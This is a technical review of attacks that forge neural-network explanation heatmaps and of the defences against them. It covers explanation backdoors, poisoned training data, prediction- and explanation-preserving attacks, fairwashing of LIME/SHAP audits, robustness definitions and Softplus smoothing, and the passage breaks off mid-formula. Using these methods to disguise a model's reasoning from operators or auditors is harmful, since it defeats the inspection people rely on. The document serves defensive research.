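# Defences against explanation-aware attacks, and whether defences built for predictions carry over

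## Attacks on explanations and where defences can act

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as the label "dog". It uses so many learned numbers that even its builders cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Post-hoc explanation methods try to recover part of this process after the network has been trained. The most common kind, feature attribution, scores each input feature by how much it counted towards the prediction. For images, software usually draws the scores over the picture as a coloured heatmap. The words explanation, attribution and heatmap all refer to these scores.

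An explanation-aware attack on a machine-learning system aims, at least in part, to control what the system's explanation shows. These attacks matter because people act on explanations. Developers use heatmaps to find faults, and in one well-known case discovered that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Some security tools use heatmaps to locate tampering in an input. Auditors use explanations to check whether a model relies on race or sex, and European law, in the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, calls for explanations of automated decisions. Noppel (2026), in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology doctoral thesis *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, argues that a forgeable explanation can leave a system worse off than no explanation, since operators tend to accept a plausible heatmap without looking further. *Adversarial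 attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey by Baniecki and Biecek (2023), describes some supporting evidence from a study in which 140 crowdworkers judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

### How attribution methods work

Some attribution methods need full access to the model's weights and internal values; researchers call these white-box methods. Simple Gradients, one of the earliest, takes the derivative of the winning class's score with respect to each input value and drops the sign:

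$$h(x) = \left|\frac{\partial \max_c l_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $l_c(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $c$. For a colour image, the method keeps the largest value among the three colour channels, so each pixel gets one score. A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would alter the output a lot.

Integrated Gradients adds up such derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images:

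$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

GradCAM works further inside the network, on the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, which still preserve the rough layout of the picture. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap is coarse and smooth, and it depends on the class. For a photo of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "dog" covers the dog rather than the cat.

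Black-box methods only need to query the model. LIME divides an image into patches and greys out random selections of them to make altered versions, about 2,000 by default. It records the model's class probability for each version, then fits a linear model to these probabilities. The linear model's weights are the explanation. SHAP also measures what happens when features are missing, but it scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that gives the feature's average contribution over the possible combinations of the other features.

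All five methods use a rule of thumb to compress a very irregular function into a short list of scores, and an attacker who knows the rule can exploit it. The gradient is the clearest example. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, like a surface of flat facets that meet at sharp edges. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, notes that the gradient is therefore constant on each facet but jumps from one facet to the next, while the prediction hardly changes across the edge.

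A function of one pixel shows how an explanation can change sharply while the output barely moves. Let $f(x) = x - 5\max(0, x - 0.5)$. At $x = 0.499$ the output is 0.499 and the slope is 1. At $x = 0.501$ the output is 0.496 and the slope is −4. The output has changed by only 0.003, but the Simple Gradients score has quadrupled in magnitude. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and an attacker can search all of them for points where the slope changes abruptly.

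The same kind of forgery works on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, as well as on older image classifiers. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows that an attacker can steer CLIP's explanation maps towards a chosen target without changing its predictions.

### From attacks on predictions to attacks on explanations

Explanation-aware attacks grew out of two older prediction-only attacks, which ignore explanations. An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation, often invisible to people, that makes the model misclassify it. The attacker typically sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how much any pixel can change and searches within that limit for the most damaging perturbation.

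A backdoor, by contrast, sits in the model. The attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes the model output a class the attacker chose. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, says that a rogue employee at the company that trains the model could plant one, as could a stranger who posts an "improved" version online. Ordinary accuracy tests miss a well-made backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger.

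Explanations often expose both attacks, especially backdoors. If a small sticker decides the prediction, a working attribution method should highlight the sticker. An attacker therefore has a reason to forge the heatmap as well, and can combine the two targets, prediction and heatmap, in three ways.

A clean model labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", and the heatmap covers the dog's head. If the model has an ordinary backdoor and an attacker adds a small patch to the lower left corner of the photograph, the label changes to "cat" and the heatmap highlights the patch, which any attentive analyst would notice.

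In a prediction-preserving attack, the model still correctly labels an image "dog", but the heatmap highlights, say, a square of empty grass. The analyst concludes that the model relies on grass, and may discard a sound model or misunderstand what it has learned.

An explanation-preserving attack instead changes the label to "cat" while the heatmap still covers the dog's head, as it would for the clean photo in a clean model. The heatmap therefore shows no sign of the patch that caused the error.

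A dual attack changes both the prediction and the explanation. The label becomes "cat" and the heatmap shows the square on the grass, so an analyst investigating the wrong label starts by looking at the wrong part of the image. Baniecki and Biecek call this variant a red herring, and they call an attack that preserves the explanation a full disguise.

A faint perturbation spread over the whole picture can produce the same three outcomes as a patch. Attackers also differ in how precisely they specify the forged heatmap. Noppel distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for one fixed heatmap such as the square, from untargeted ones, which push the heatmap as far as possible from the original. Semitargeted attacks fall between the two and compute their target from the original heatmap, for example by inverting it or suppressing the relevance of one region.

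### What the attacker controls

The harm an attacker can do, and the defences that might stop it, depend on what the attacker controls. Noppel distinguishes between control over inputs, training data, the model and the whole system.

Researchers have most often studied attackers who control the model's inputs. The attacker perturbs an image before it reaches the model, usually with a limit on how visible the change can be. Some attacks change only a small region, and some use one fixed perturbation that must work on every image. Tailoring a perturbation to each image is too slow for an attacker who must process a stream of images quickly. In Noppel's measurements, crafting perturbations for ten images against GradCAM on a standard pretrained network took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

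An attacker who controls the model avoids that work. In an explanation backdoor, the attacker trains or retrains the network so that a trigger produces a forged explanation, and from then on only has to place the trigger. The main constraint is that the victim must accept the model, so on clean inputs its accuracy has to stay close to that of an unmanipulated model and its heatmaps should look normal. Noppel describes earlier manipulations that need no trigger, in which attackers swapped the explanations of two classes or made a model show the same heatmap for any input.

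An attacker who can alter only the training data has a harder job. Mislabelled pictures can teach a model a wrong label, but it is less clear how they would teach it a wrong heatmap. One group managed it by surrounding chosen pictures with poisoned ones, which took considerable resources and worked for only a few pictures at a time. A master's thesis that Noppel supervised planted explanation backdoors through data alone, but every training picture had to carry a perturbation, and a different model of graphics card or a different order of training batches was enough to break the attack. In what Noppel calls composite attacks, poisoned data only plant an ordinary backdoor for the prediction, and the attacker forges the heatmap later by perturbing the input.

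Finally, the attacker may run the whole system. A company that wants to hide a biased model can use it for real applicants and send the odd-looking inputs that LIME generates to a harmless model, so that the explanation describes the harmless one. Researchers call this fairwashing. It usually deceives an outside auditor, whereas the other attacks mostly deceive the system's own operator.

### Where a defence can act

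*SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a systematisation of the research up to then, sorts defences by the stage of a model's life at which they act. Noppel's thesis keeps this scheme but revises some of the paper's judgements. Defences can act at four points in training, at three in operation, and on the explanation method itself. At most of these points there is a large literature on prediction-only attacks and a small one on attacks on explanations, which raises the question of whether the older defences carry over, meaning that they work unchanged against attacks they were not designed for.

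A developer can check the data for poisoned samples before training. Many methods exist for this. Activation clustering, for instance, groups training samples by the neuron activity they cause and looks for a suspicious cluster. Noppel knows of no data check made for explanation-aware attacks. Some existing checks look for odd patterns in the heatmaps of training images, which makes them a natural target for an attacker who can forge heatmaps.

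Anyone who downloads a model or pays another company to train it should check the model and repair it if necessary. *Neural Cleanse* introduced a method that measures the smallest change needed to push inputs into each class, and flags a class that is suspiciously easy to reach. Fine-pruning alternates between removing neurons and retraining the network on clean data, so that the trigger no longer affects the model. In 2024 Noppel and Wressnegger expected repair methods like fine-pruning to remove explanation backdoors too, with a reservation about backdoors that preserve the prediction. The 2026 thesis calls this an open question, because pruning relies on a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and nobody has established that explanation backdoors have such neurons. That caution seems justified, because activation clustering, Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and image denoising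 all failed to stop one explanation backdoor when its designers tested them. Noppel lists only one repair method made for explanation-aware manipulation. It replaces the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values between layers, with a different kind of normalisation.

Architecture also matters. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a rounded version of it, smooths out the jumps in the gradients. Bayesian neural networks, which use a distribution over weights instead of a single set, first drew attention as a way to protect predictions, and Noppel reports that later work found a similar benefit for explanations.

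More defences act on the training procedure than at any other point. The standard protection for predictions is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. For explanations, researchers have added penalties on gradients that change too quickly between neighbouring inputs, or have extended adversarial training so that the training attacks forge heatmaps too. These additions require more computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid most of this extra computation by using the ordinary learning process to make explanations stable, although attributions based on softmax attention, the mechanism at the core of most transformer models, often don't become more stable. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for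 Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) argues that a heatmap can be stable under attack while the model still relies on the wrong features, and that earlier methods seldom addressed both unstable heatmaps and reliance on the wrong features.

Researchers have most directly tested whether defences built for predictions also protect explanations at the training stage. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary adversarial training with versions built for explanations and found that the ordinary kind was enough to protect GradCAM heatmaps.

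Once the model is in use, the operator can inspect each input and reject or clean it. Cleaning often means having a generative model redraw the image to try to remove any perturbation. Noppel expects this to work against explanation-aware attacks too, arguing that forging a heatmap takes at least as large a perturbation as forging a label. Whether cleaning does work against these attacks still needs to be tested. Two other input filters depend on GradCAM heatmaps. SentiNet uses the heatmap to find a suspected trigger, and Februus cuts out the region the heatmap marks as most relevant and paints it over, but Noppel's explanation backdoors evaded both filters.

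Model monitoring means collecting suspicious inputs over time and repeating the model checks with them. This can reveal a backdoor that a single check before deployment may miss, because the backdoor may be detectable only after someone has used the trigger.

Checks of input-output behaviour are useful to outsiders, such as a regulator who can query a system but not inspect its internals. Explanations give the regulator more to examine than labels alone, but they also give the operator more to falsify. Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence suited to such checks. It looks for abnormal inputs among those that LIME or SHAP generates and removes them, and it can also reveal that a model treats such inputs differently from real ones.

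A defender can change the explanation method without changing the model, by averaging heatmaps over several noisy copies of the input, combining the results of different methods, or projecting the heatmap onto directions in which real data vary. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) traces a weakness of GradCAM to its use of only part of the model's decision, and introduces a version that contrasts the classes with each other. This version matches GradCAM on models that haven't been manipulated and resists manipulation by models trained to produce misleading heatmaps.

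The table compares the eight points. "Tested" means that someone has run a prediction-only defence against an explanation-aware attack, whatever the outcome, and "expected" means that the case is based on argument.

| Point | Typical prediction-only defence | Defence made for explanations | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Activation clustering | None known to Noppel | Tested on one attack; otherwise open |
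| Model check and repair | Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning | Replacing batch-normalisation layers | Tested on one attack; otherwise expected (detection) or open (repair) |
| Architecture | Bayesian neural networks | Softplus in place of ReLU | Tested |
| Training procedure | Ordinary adversarial training | Penalties on unstable gradients; explanation-aware adversarial training | Tested |
| Input checks | Redrawing the input with a generative model; SentiNet and Februus | None known to Noppel for cleaning | Tested for SentiNet, Februus and simple denoising; expected for generative cleaning |
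| Model monitoring | Repeating model checks on collected inputs | None listed by Noppel | Open |
| Input-output behaviour | Auditing predictions for bias | Screening the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate | Open |
| Explanation method | None, since it plays no part in the prediction | Averaging, combining or projecting heatmaps; DiffGradCAM | Does not arise |

Research effort is uneven across these rows. Baniecki and Biecek list 21 works on defending explanations and match them with the attacks they address. Most deal with perturbed inputs or attacks that deceive LIME and SHAP. Backdoors and poisoned data had no clear defence when they wrote. They also note disagreement over whether to patch the explanation method or improve the model. The choice depends partly on who is defending. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can change how it computes heatmaps, but it cannot check the training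 data.

### Why protection might carry over, and why it might not

Defences for predictions are older, better understood and often already in place. If they also protected explanations, much less new work would be needed. But nobody built them for that purpose, so we need a reason to expect them to work.

Defences built for predictions may carry over to explanations because attacks on both use the same means. Some attacks forge a heatmap by perturbing the input, and a filter that destroys fine patterns works the same way whether those patterns target the prediction or the explanation. Similarly, a backdoor that manipulates explanations still relies on a trigger that someone has to place in the picture.

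Adversarial examples are easy to find where the model's output changes steeply, and forged gradients are easy to find where the gradient changes sharply. Training that flattens the output around each input may well make both harder to find. Conversely, Baniecki and Biecek report that one training penalty designed to stabilise explanations also made predictions harder to attack.

But steepness and curvature are different properties. In the toy function, the output barely moved while the slope went from 1 to −4. A defence that guarantees a stable label does not guarantee a stable slope, and only an experiment can show whether the slope becomes stable as a side effect. The result may also vary with the explanation method, since GradCAM averages gradients over whole activation maps, while Simple Gradients shows them nearly raw.

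Many defences also look for signs that an explanation-aware attack need not produce. Neural Cleanse searches for a class that inputs can be moved into with an unusually small change, but a prediction-preserving backdoor leaves predictions unchanged and so creates no such class. Accuracy tests also miss the backdoor because the labels stay correct. Filters like SentiNet are even more vulnerable because they rely on the heatmap, which the attacker controls.

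Explanation-aware attackers also differ in their goals. A defence that keeps heatmaps steady hinders an attacker who wants to change them, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that it helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change the label while keeping the heatmap the same.

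## What a robust explanation is and which attackers it stops

Most definitions of a robust explanation start from the idea that a heatmap should hardly change if the input hardly changes. To test or prove this, a defender must decide which inputs to compare and how far their heatmaps may differ. Researchers have made both choices in different ways, often under the same name. Noppel and Wressnegger found that different authors use "attributional robustness" to mean different properties. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses "continuity" for both steadiness under harmless changes and resistance to deliberate manipulation.

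### Two restrictions and three constraints

Noppel and Wressnegger build their definitions from restrictions and constraints. A restriction selects the pairs of inputs to which a definition applies, and a constraint sets what must hold for the heatmaps of every such pair. In the table, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are two inputs, $F$ gives the predicted class, $h$ gives the heatmap, $d_X$ measures the distance between inputs, and $d_E$ measures the distance between heatmaps.

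| Part | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The inputs are close together | $d_X(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$ |
| Restriction | The model predicts the same class | $F(x) = F(\tilde{x})$ |
| Constraint | The heatmaps are identical | $h(x) = h(\tilde{x})$ |
| Constraint | The heatmaps lie within a fixed distance | $d_E(h(x),h(\tilde{x})) \le \eta$ |
| Constraint | The heatmap changes at most $K$ times as fast as the input (Lipschitz continuity) | $d_E(h(x),h(\tilde{x})) \le K\,d_X(x,\tilde{x})$ |

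The same-class restriction exists because heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" explain different outputs, so it may be unreasonable to expect them to match. All three constraints also ignore overall scale, so either heatmap can be multiplied by a positive number before the two are compared, much as display software rescales scores to run from 0 to 1.

A defender can use either restriction, both or neither. Combined with three constraints, these four choices give twelve notions of robustness. Some are too strict to be useful. For example, requiring identical heatmaps within each class would mean that every image of a dog had the same heatmap.

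The notions form a hierarchy, because meeting a strict one guarantees some of the weaker ones. Suppose the Lipschitz constraint holds with $K = 3$ and the inputs are at most $\epsilon = 0.1$ apart. Their heatmaps then differ by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the fixed-distance constraint holds for any limit $\eta$ of 0.3 or more. In general, this guarantee requires $\eta \ge K\epsilon$. The 2024 paper states this lemma with the inequality reversed, which would wrongly imply that the heatmaps in this example differ by at most 0.1. Its proof uses the correct inequality, and Noppel corrects the lemma in the thesis.

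A fixed-distance guarantee does not imply a Lipschitz guarantee. In the one-pixel function from the previous section, the Simple Gradients score is 1 just below 0.5 and 4 just above it. Leaving rescaling aside, any two scores differ by at most 3, so a fixed limit of 3 holds everywhere. But the inputs 0.499 and 0.501 are only 0.002 apart, so the Lipschitz constraint would need a $K$ of at least 1,500, and inputs closer to 0.5 on either side would need a larger $K$. The full jump can therefore follow a very small perturbation under a fixed-distance guarantee, but not under a Lipschitz guarantee, which limits the change in the explanation in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

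A Lipschitz guarantee for close pairs also extends to distant ones. If $K = 3$ and the guarantee covers pairs up to 0.1 apart, two images 0.18 apart are each 0.09 from the image halfway between them. The heatmap changes by at most 0.27 over each half and so by at most 0.54 in total, which is three times the distance between the two images. This works as long as every in-between image is a valid input. It fails under the same-class restriction, because the model may classify the image halfway between two dogs as a cat.

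### One input or all inputs

A certificate is a proven guarantee, usually about one input at a time. For a given photograph, it guarantees some property of every altered version within some radius. A guarantee for the whole system would need one radius that works for every photograph, and such a radius may not exist.

In the one-pixel function, the score stays exactly the same within a radius of 0.1 around the input 0.4, but only within 0.001 around 0.499. The radius shrinks towards zero as inputs approach the edge. Real ReLU networks behave in the same way. For a given image, a defender can compute the largest ball that fits inside the surrounding flat facet, and the Simple Gradients heatmap is constant in that ball. If a single radius worked for all images, one could move from any image to any other in steps smaller than that radius without changing the heatmap, so every image would have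 the same heatmap.

Noppel describes a similar obstacle for bounds based on the curvature of the model's surface. In a two-class example, the boundary between the classes bends so that two inputs need incompatible radii, and only a radius of zero suits both. More computing power would not help, because the obstacle is the shape of the boundary. In practice, an operator who certifies a thousand test images has a guarantee for each of those images but not for any new one.

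### Which attackers each notion stops

A same-class notion of robustness is enough against a prediction-preserving attacker. The attack keeps the label, so each attacked input and its original are a same-class pair, and the guarantee limits how much the heatmap can change between them.

A dual attacker changes the label as well as the heatmap, so a stability requirement limited to nearby inputs of the same class does not cover the attack. The defender can extend the requirement to all nearby inputs, whatever their labels, but this helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who needs the heatmap to stay the same when the label changes.

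To catch this attacker, the defender could require the heatmap to change visibly whenever the label flips. But this requirement would help an untargeted dual attacker, because flipping the label would then change the heatmap too. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how much such requirements conflict.

| Requirement | Prediction-preserving attack | Untargeted dual attack | Explanation-preserving attack |
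|---|---|---|---|
| Stable among close inputs of the same class | Limits it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Stable among all close inputs | Limits it | Limits the change in the heatmap | Helps it |
| Must change when the label flips | Does not apply | Helps it | Exposes it |

The last cell in the first row differs from Noppel's account, in which every notion in the hierarchy helps an explanation-preserving attacker. Taken literally, a same-class notion guarantees nothing about two inputs with different labels. It could still help such an attacker indirectly if training for stability within a class also made heatmaps more stable across the class boundary.

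### Does the conflict depend on predictions that can flip?

The conflict arises only for pairs of close inputs with different labels. If no perturbation within the limit can change the label, no such pairs exist, and explanation-preserving and dual attacks both fail. Only prediction-preserving attacks remain, and a notion of robustness that compares inputs of the same class covers them. A defender who can secure the predictions therefore avoids this conflict, at least for perturbations within the limit, which excludes large visible patches and backdoor triggers.

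Stable explanations might even secure the predictions by themselves. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved a result for "complete" explanation methods, whose scores for a class add up to the model's raw score for that class. Integrated Gradients has this property up to a constant, as does CAM, the predecessor of GradCAM. Suppose a model scores a photograph 8 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". To flip the label, an attacker must close the gap of 6 by lowering the dog score, raising the cat score or both. Since each heatmap adds up to its class score, the pixel changes in the two heatmaps must total at least 6, or 3 per heatmap on average:

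$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert h_y(x)-h_y(\tilde{x})\rVert_1+\lVert h_{y'}(x)-h_{y'}(\tilde{x})\rVert_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(l_y(x)-l_{y'}(x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the original class, $y'$ is the attacker's class, $h_y$ is the heatmap for class $y$, and $l_y$ is the raw score for that class. If a defender can guarantee that the left side stays below 3, no attack can change this prediction from dog to cat. Strong enough stability would therefore stop the explanation-preserving attacker.

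However, the proof compares two heatmaps for each image, one per class, at their original scale. An operator normally sees only the heatmap for the winning class, and so compares the dog heatmap before the attack with the cat heatmap after it, which can look alike. Rescaling weakens the guarantee further, because halving every score in the dog heatmap leaves the rescaled picture unchanged, even though the dog score falls from 8 to 4. The notions in the hierarchy allow such rescaling, so the proof does not apply to them as they stand.

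Boopathy and colleagues found that models kept more labels correct under attack when training also stabilised the second heatmap. They trained models to keep CAM heatmaps stable under attack, without directly training them to classify attacked images correctly, and then tried to flip the labels of 200 test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, models trained to stabilise the heatmaps for both the true class and rival classes kept 27% of labels correct at the perturbation size used in training. Models trained to stabilise only the true class's heatmap kept 6.5% correct, compared with 6% for a model with no defence.

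A similar argument applies to SHAP. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so they can be stable only if the output is. If a loan model has 20 features and no SHAP value can change by more than 0.01, the predicted probability can change by at most 0.2, so an applicant's predicted probability of repaying cannot drop from 90% to below 70%. For an image with 10,000 pixels, the same tolerance would allow a change of 100, which does not limit a probability.

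*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured both kinds of failure. It counted an explanation as failing if the label stayed the same but the correlation between the two heatmaps fell below 0.4, or if the label flipped but the correlation stayed above 0.6. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients was among the best methods on the first test but had no such advantage on the second. The researchers attribute this to the method's averaging over many points, most of which have normal heatmaps, so the result tends to look normal even after a flip. The averaging that steadies a heatmap can therefore also hide an attack.

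Changing the model worked better. In the same study, ordinary adversarial training improved both measures but reduced accuracy somewhat. On the digits, the worst correlation between heatmaps with the same label rose from 0.06 to 0.21, and the highest correlation after a label flip fell from 0.93 to 0.59. On CIFAR-10, the highest correlation after a flip fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, so the main benefit there was probably making flips much harder to find.

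Noppel's experiments support the same conclusion. Noppel trained image classifiers against one attacker's goal at a time, then tested them against the others, using GradCAM heatmaps as the explanations. In one set of models, training against explanation-preserving attacks also protected against prediction-preserving ones, with a vulnerability of only 0.02. But under the explanation-preserving attacks they were trained against, these models still labelled only 37% of images correctly, while their heatmaps changed by 0.01 on average, so an operator watching the heatmaps would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

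The dilemma is therefore real for current models, because attackers can still flip many of their predictions and operators usually see a single rescaled heatmap. However, the three kinds of protection are not inherently incompatible. The hierarchy lacks a separate requirement that predictions be stable, which steady heatmaps do not guarantee. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise call the stability of explanations a misleading proxy for the robustness of decisions.

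### Is stability the right goal?

A method that highlights the centre of every image, whatever the model does, satisfies all twelve notions without explaining the model's output. An explanation therefore needs fidelity as well as stability, where fidelity means that it reflects what the model relies on. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) treats stability as a useful diagnostic but not as sufficient evidence of fidelity, because an explanation can keep highlighting the same features even if they have little influence on the output.

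Robustness and fidelity may conflict. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method tested but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients was less robust but more faithful.

There is also a good argument for stability. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient explanation becomes informative about the model if it is locally stable. The gradient at one point reveals almost nothing about a function that may bend sharply nearby, but if the gradient is known to stay steady around that point, it describes the whole neighbourhood. This argument does not apply to the always-central heatmap, which is not computed from the model.

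Kiourti and colleagues also dispute which inputs count as similar. In one of their examples, faint random noise made the model misclassify about half of the altered images, and slightly stronger noise made it misclassify 85%. They argue that comparing heatmaps across such images measures the weakness of the model, not of the explanation method. They instead compare heatmaps only between similar images that also get close raw scores for the predicted class. This measure ranked explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models, which makes it useful for choosing a method. As a security requirement, it is weaker than the hierarchy's notions because it averages over generated images, whereas an attacker would look for the worst one, and because it leaves out attacks that change the score a lot.

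Stability claims also need to name the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared three chest X-ray classifiers that were almost equally accurate. InceptionV3 was the most stable under one variant of GradCAM, and DenseNet201 under another. The hierarchy allows for this because its notions apply to a model and an explanation method together, but a certificate that mentions only the model would mean little.

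*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) treats an explanation as a selection of important features and, instead of comparing heatmaps, checks whether the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added. "Hard" stability requires the prediction to stay the same for every such addition up to a set number of features, and "soft" stability measures how often it does. In principle this could expose an explanation-preserving attack, though that expectation is based on the definition and not on a test against attackers. For example, if the heatmap selects the dog's head but a small patch causes the label "cat", adding the patch to the selection should change the prediction.

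## Making the network smoother

A gradient heatmap can change abruptly only if the network's gradient does, so a defender can try to protect the heatmap by making the gradient change more slowly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) arrived at this idea by studying an attack in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, they altered 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods so that each photograph's heatmap resembled that of a different photograph. The heatmap for a picture of a dog, for instance, resembled the one for a picture of a cat. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

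Their explanation is geometric. All images that get the same score for a class form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any image is at right angles to that surface. An attacker who wants to keep the score unchanged has to move the image along the surface. This hardly changes the gradient's direction or the heatmap where the surface is nearly flat, but even a tiny step can turn the gradient a lot where the surface bends sharply.

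### From one neuron to a bound

A single neuron shows where the sharp bends come from. Between the inputs −0.01 and 0.01, the gradient of a ReLU neuron goes from 0 to 1. Softplus rounds off the corner at 0:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x}), \qquad \text{softplus}_\beta'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharp the corner is. With $\beta = 8$, the gradient rises only from about 0.48 to 0.52 over the same step. With $\beta = 1000$, it again rises from almost 0 to almost 1, because Softplus is then nearly identical to ReLU.

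Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to whole networks. Let $g$ be the score of the predicted class and $h = \nabla g$ its gradient, before any processing for display. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, and each entry gives the rate at which one pixel's gradient changes as another pixel changes. Now move from the original image $x$ to the attacked image $\tilde{x}$ along some path $\gamma(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At each moment the gradient changes at the rate $H\gamma'$, so the total change is

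$$h(\tilde{x}) - h(x) = \int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\,dt$$

The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, which gives the bound:

$$\lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)\rVert \;\le\; \int_0^1 \lVert H(\gamma(t))\rVert_F\,\lVert\gamma'(t)\rVert\,dt \;\le\; H^{*} L(\gamma)$$

Here $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, $H^*$ is the largest value of this norm anywhere, and $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path. On a straight path, $L$ is the size of the perturbation, so the bound is the Lipschitz constraint of the previous section with $K = H^*$. For the single Softplus neuron, the second derivative is at most $\beta/4 = 2$ and the path is 0.02 long. The bound is then $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$, which is almost exactly the change from 0.48 to 0.52.

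For a fully connected Softplus network with $L$ layers and weight matrices $W^{(l)}$, the 2020 paper also limits the Hessian itself:

$$\lVert H\rVert_F \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert_F^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert_F\Big)$$

A defender can thus lower $\beta$, shrink the weights, or penalise the Hessian directly during training. The formula is a good guide to what helps, but it makes a poor certificate. One of the paper's six-layer networks had an average weight norm of 11.2 and $\beta = 10$. If every layer had that norm, the formula would allow a Hessian norm of about $10^{13}$, while the measured average was 92. (The network was convolutional, so the comparison is only rough.)

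ReLU needs separate treatment because its second derivative is zero on each facet and infinite at the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues instead add up the jumps in the gradient at the kinks, and find that the squared change in the gradient is at most $N P^2$, where $N$ is the number of kinks the path crosses and $P$ is the product of the weight norms. This bound adds little in practice. No gradient of such a network can be longer than $P$, so two gradients never differ by more than $2P$, and the squared change never exceeds $4P^2$. Counting kinks therefore improves the bound only when the path crosses fewer than four, though the advice to keep the weights small still holds.

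### Softplus at explanation time

The easiest measure leaves the trained network unchanged. In the 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions and swapped in Softplus only to compute the heatmap, so accuracy could not fall. A Softplus $\beta$ of around 1 worked well. As they lowered $\beta$, the heatmaps forged by an attack became more like the originals.

They also considered an adaptive attacker, who knows about the swap and attacks the smoothed heatmap directly. In 100 targeted attacks with $\beta = 0.8$, most forged heatmaps were further from the attacker's target than without smoothing, although the perturbations were just as visible or slightly more so. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, one per noisy copy, while Softplus needed one.

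Softplus gives the attacker useful gradients, which is another reason, besides the numbers, to trust this result. Some defences only look strong because they remove those gradients, and a better attack gets around them. Forging a gradient heatmap by optimisation requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore built their attacks on a Softplus copy and then tested the images on the ReLU original.

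Smoothing can make a heatmap less faithful to the network that made the prediction. Softplus differs from ReLU by up to $(\ln 2)/\beta$ at each neuron, which is 0.09 for $\beta = 8$ but 0.87 for $\beta = 0.8$. Over many layers, these differences can add up to a noticeably different function, and the heatmap then explains that function instead of the original. The 2019 experiments compared heatmaps with each other but did not test how well the smoothed ones reflect the ReLU network.

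### Smoothing during training

Training the network with Softplus from the start removes that mismatch, since the same function then makes the prediction and produces the heatmap. The 2020 paper tried this together with two other measures.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, by an amount proportional to a setting $\lambda$. Developers already use it to help networks generalise to new data, and it adds almost no computing time.

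Penalising the Hessian is more direct and more expensive. The developer adds $\zeta\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ to the training loss, where $\zeta$ sets the strength. Computing the exact norm takes a backward pass through the network for every input value, or 3,072 passes for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which uses these measures as baselines for a method that ignores curvature altogether, calls the exact version very time-consuming. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm instead. They draw a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries and use the identity

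$$\lVert H\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Hv\rVert^2$$

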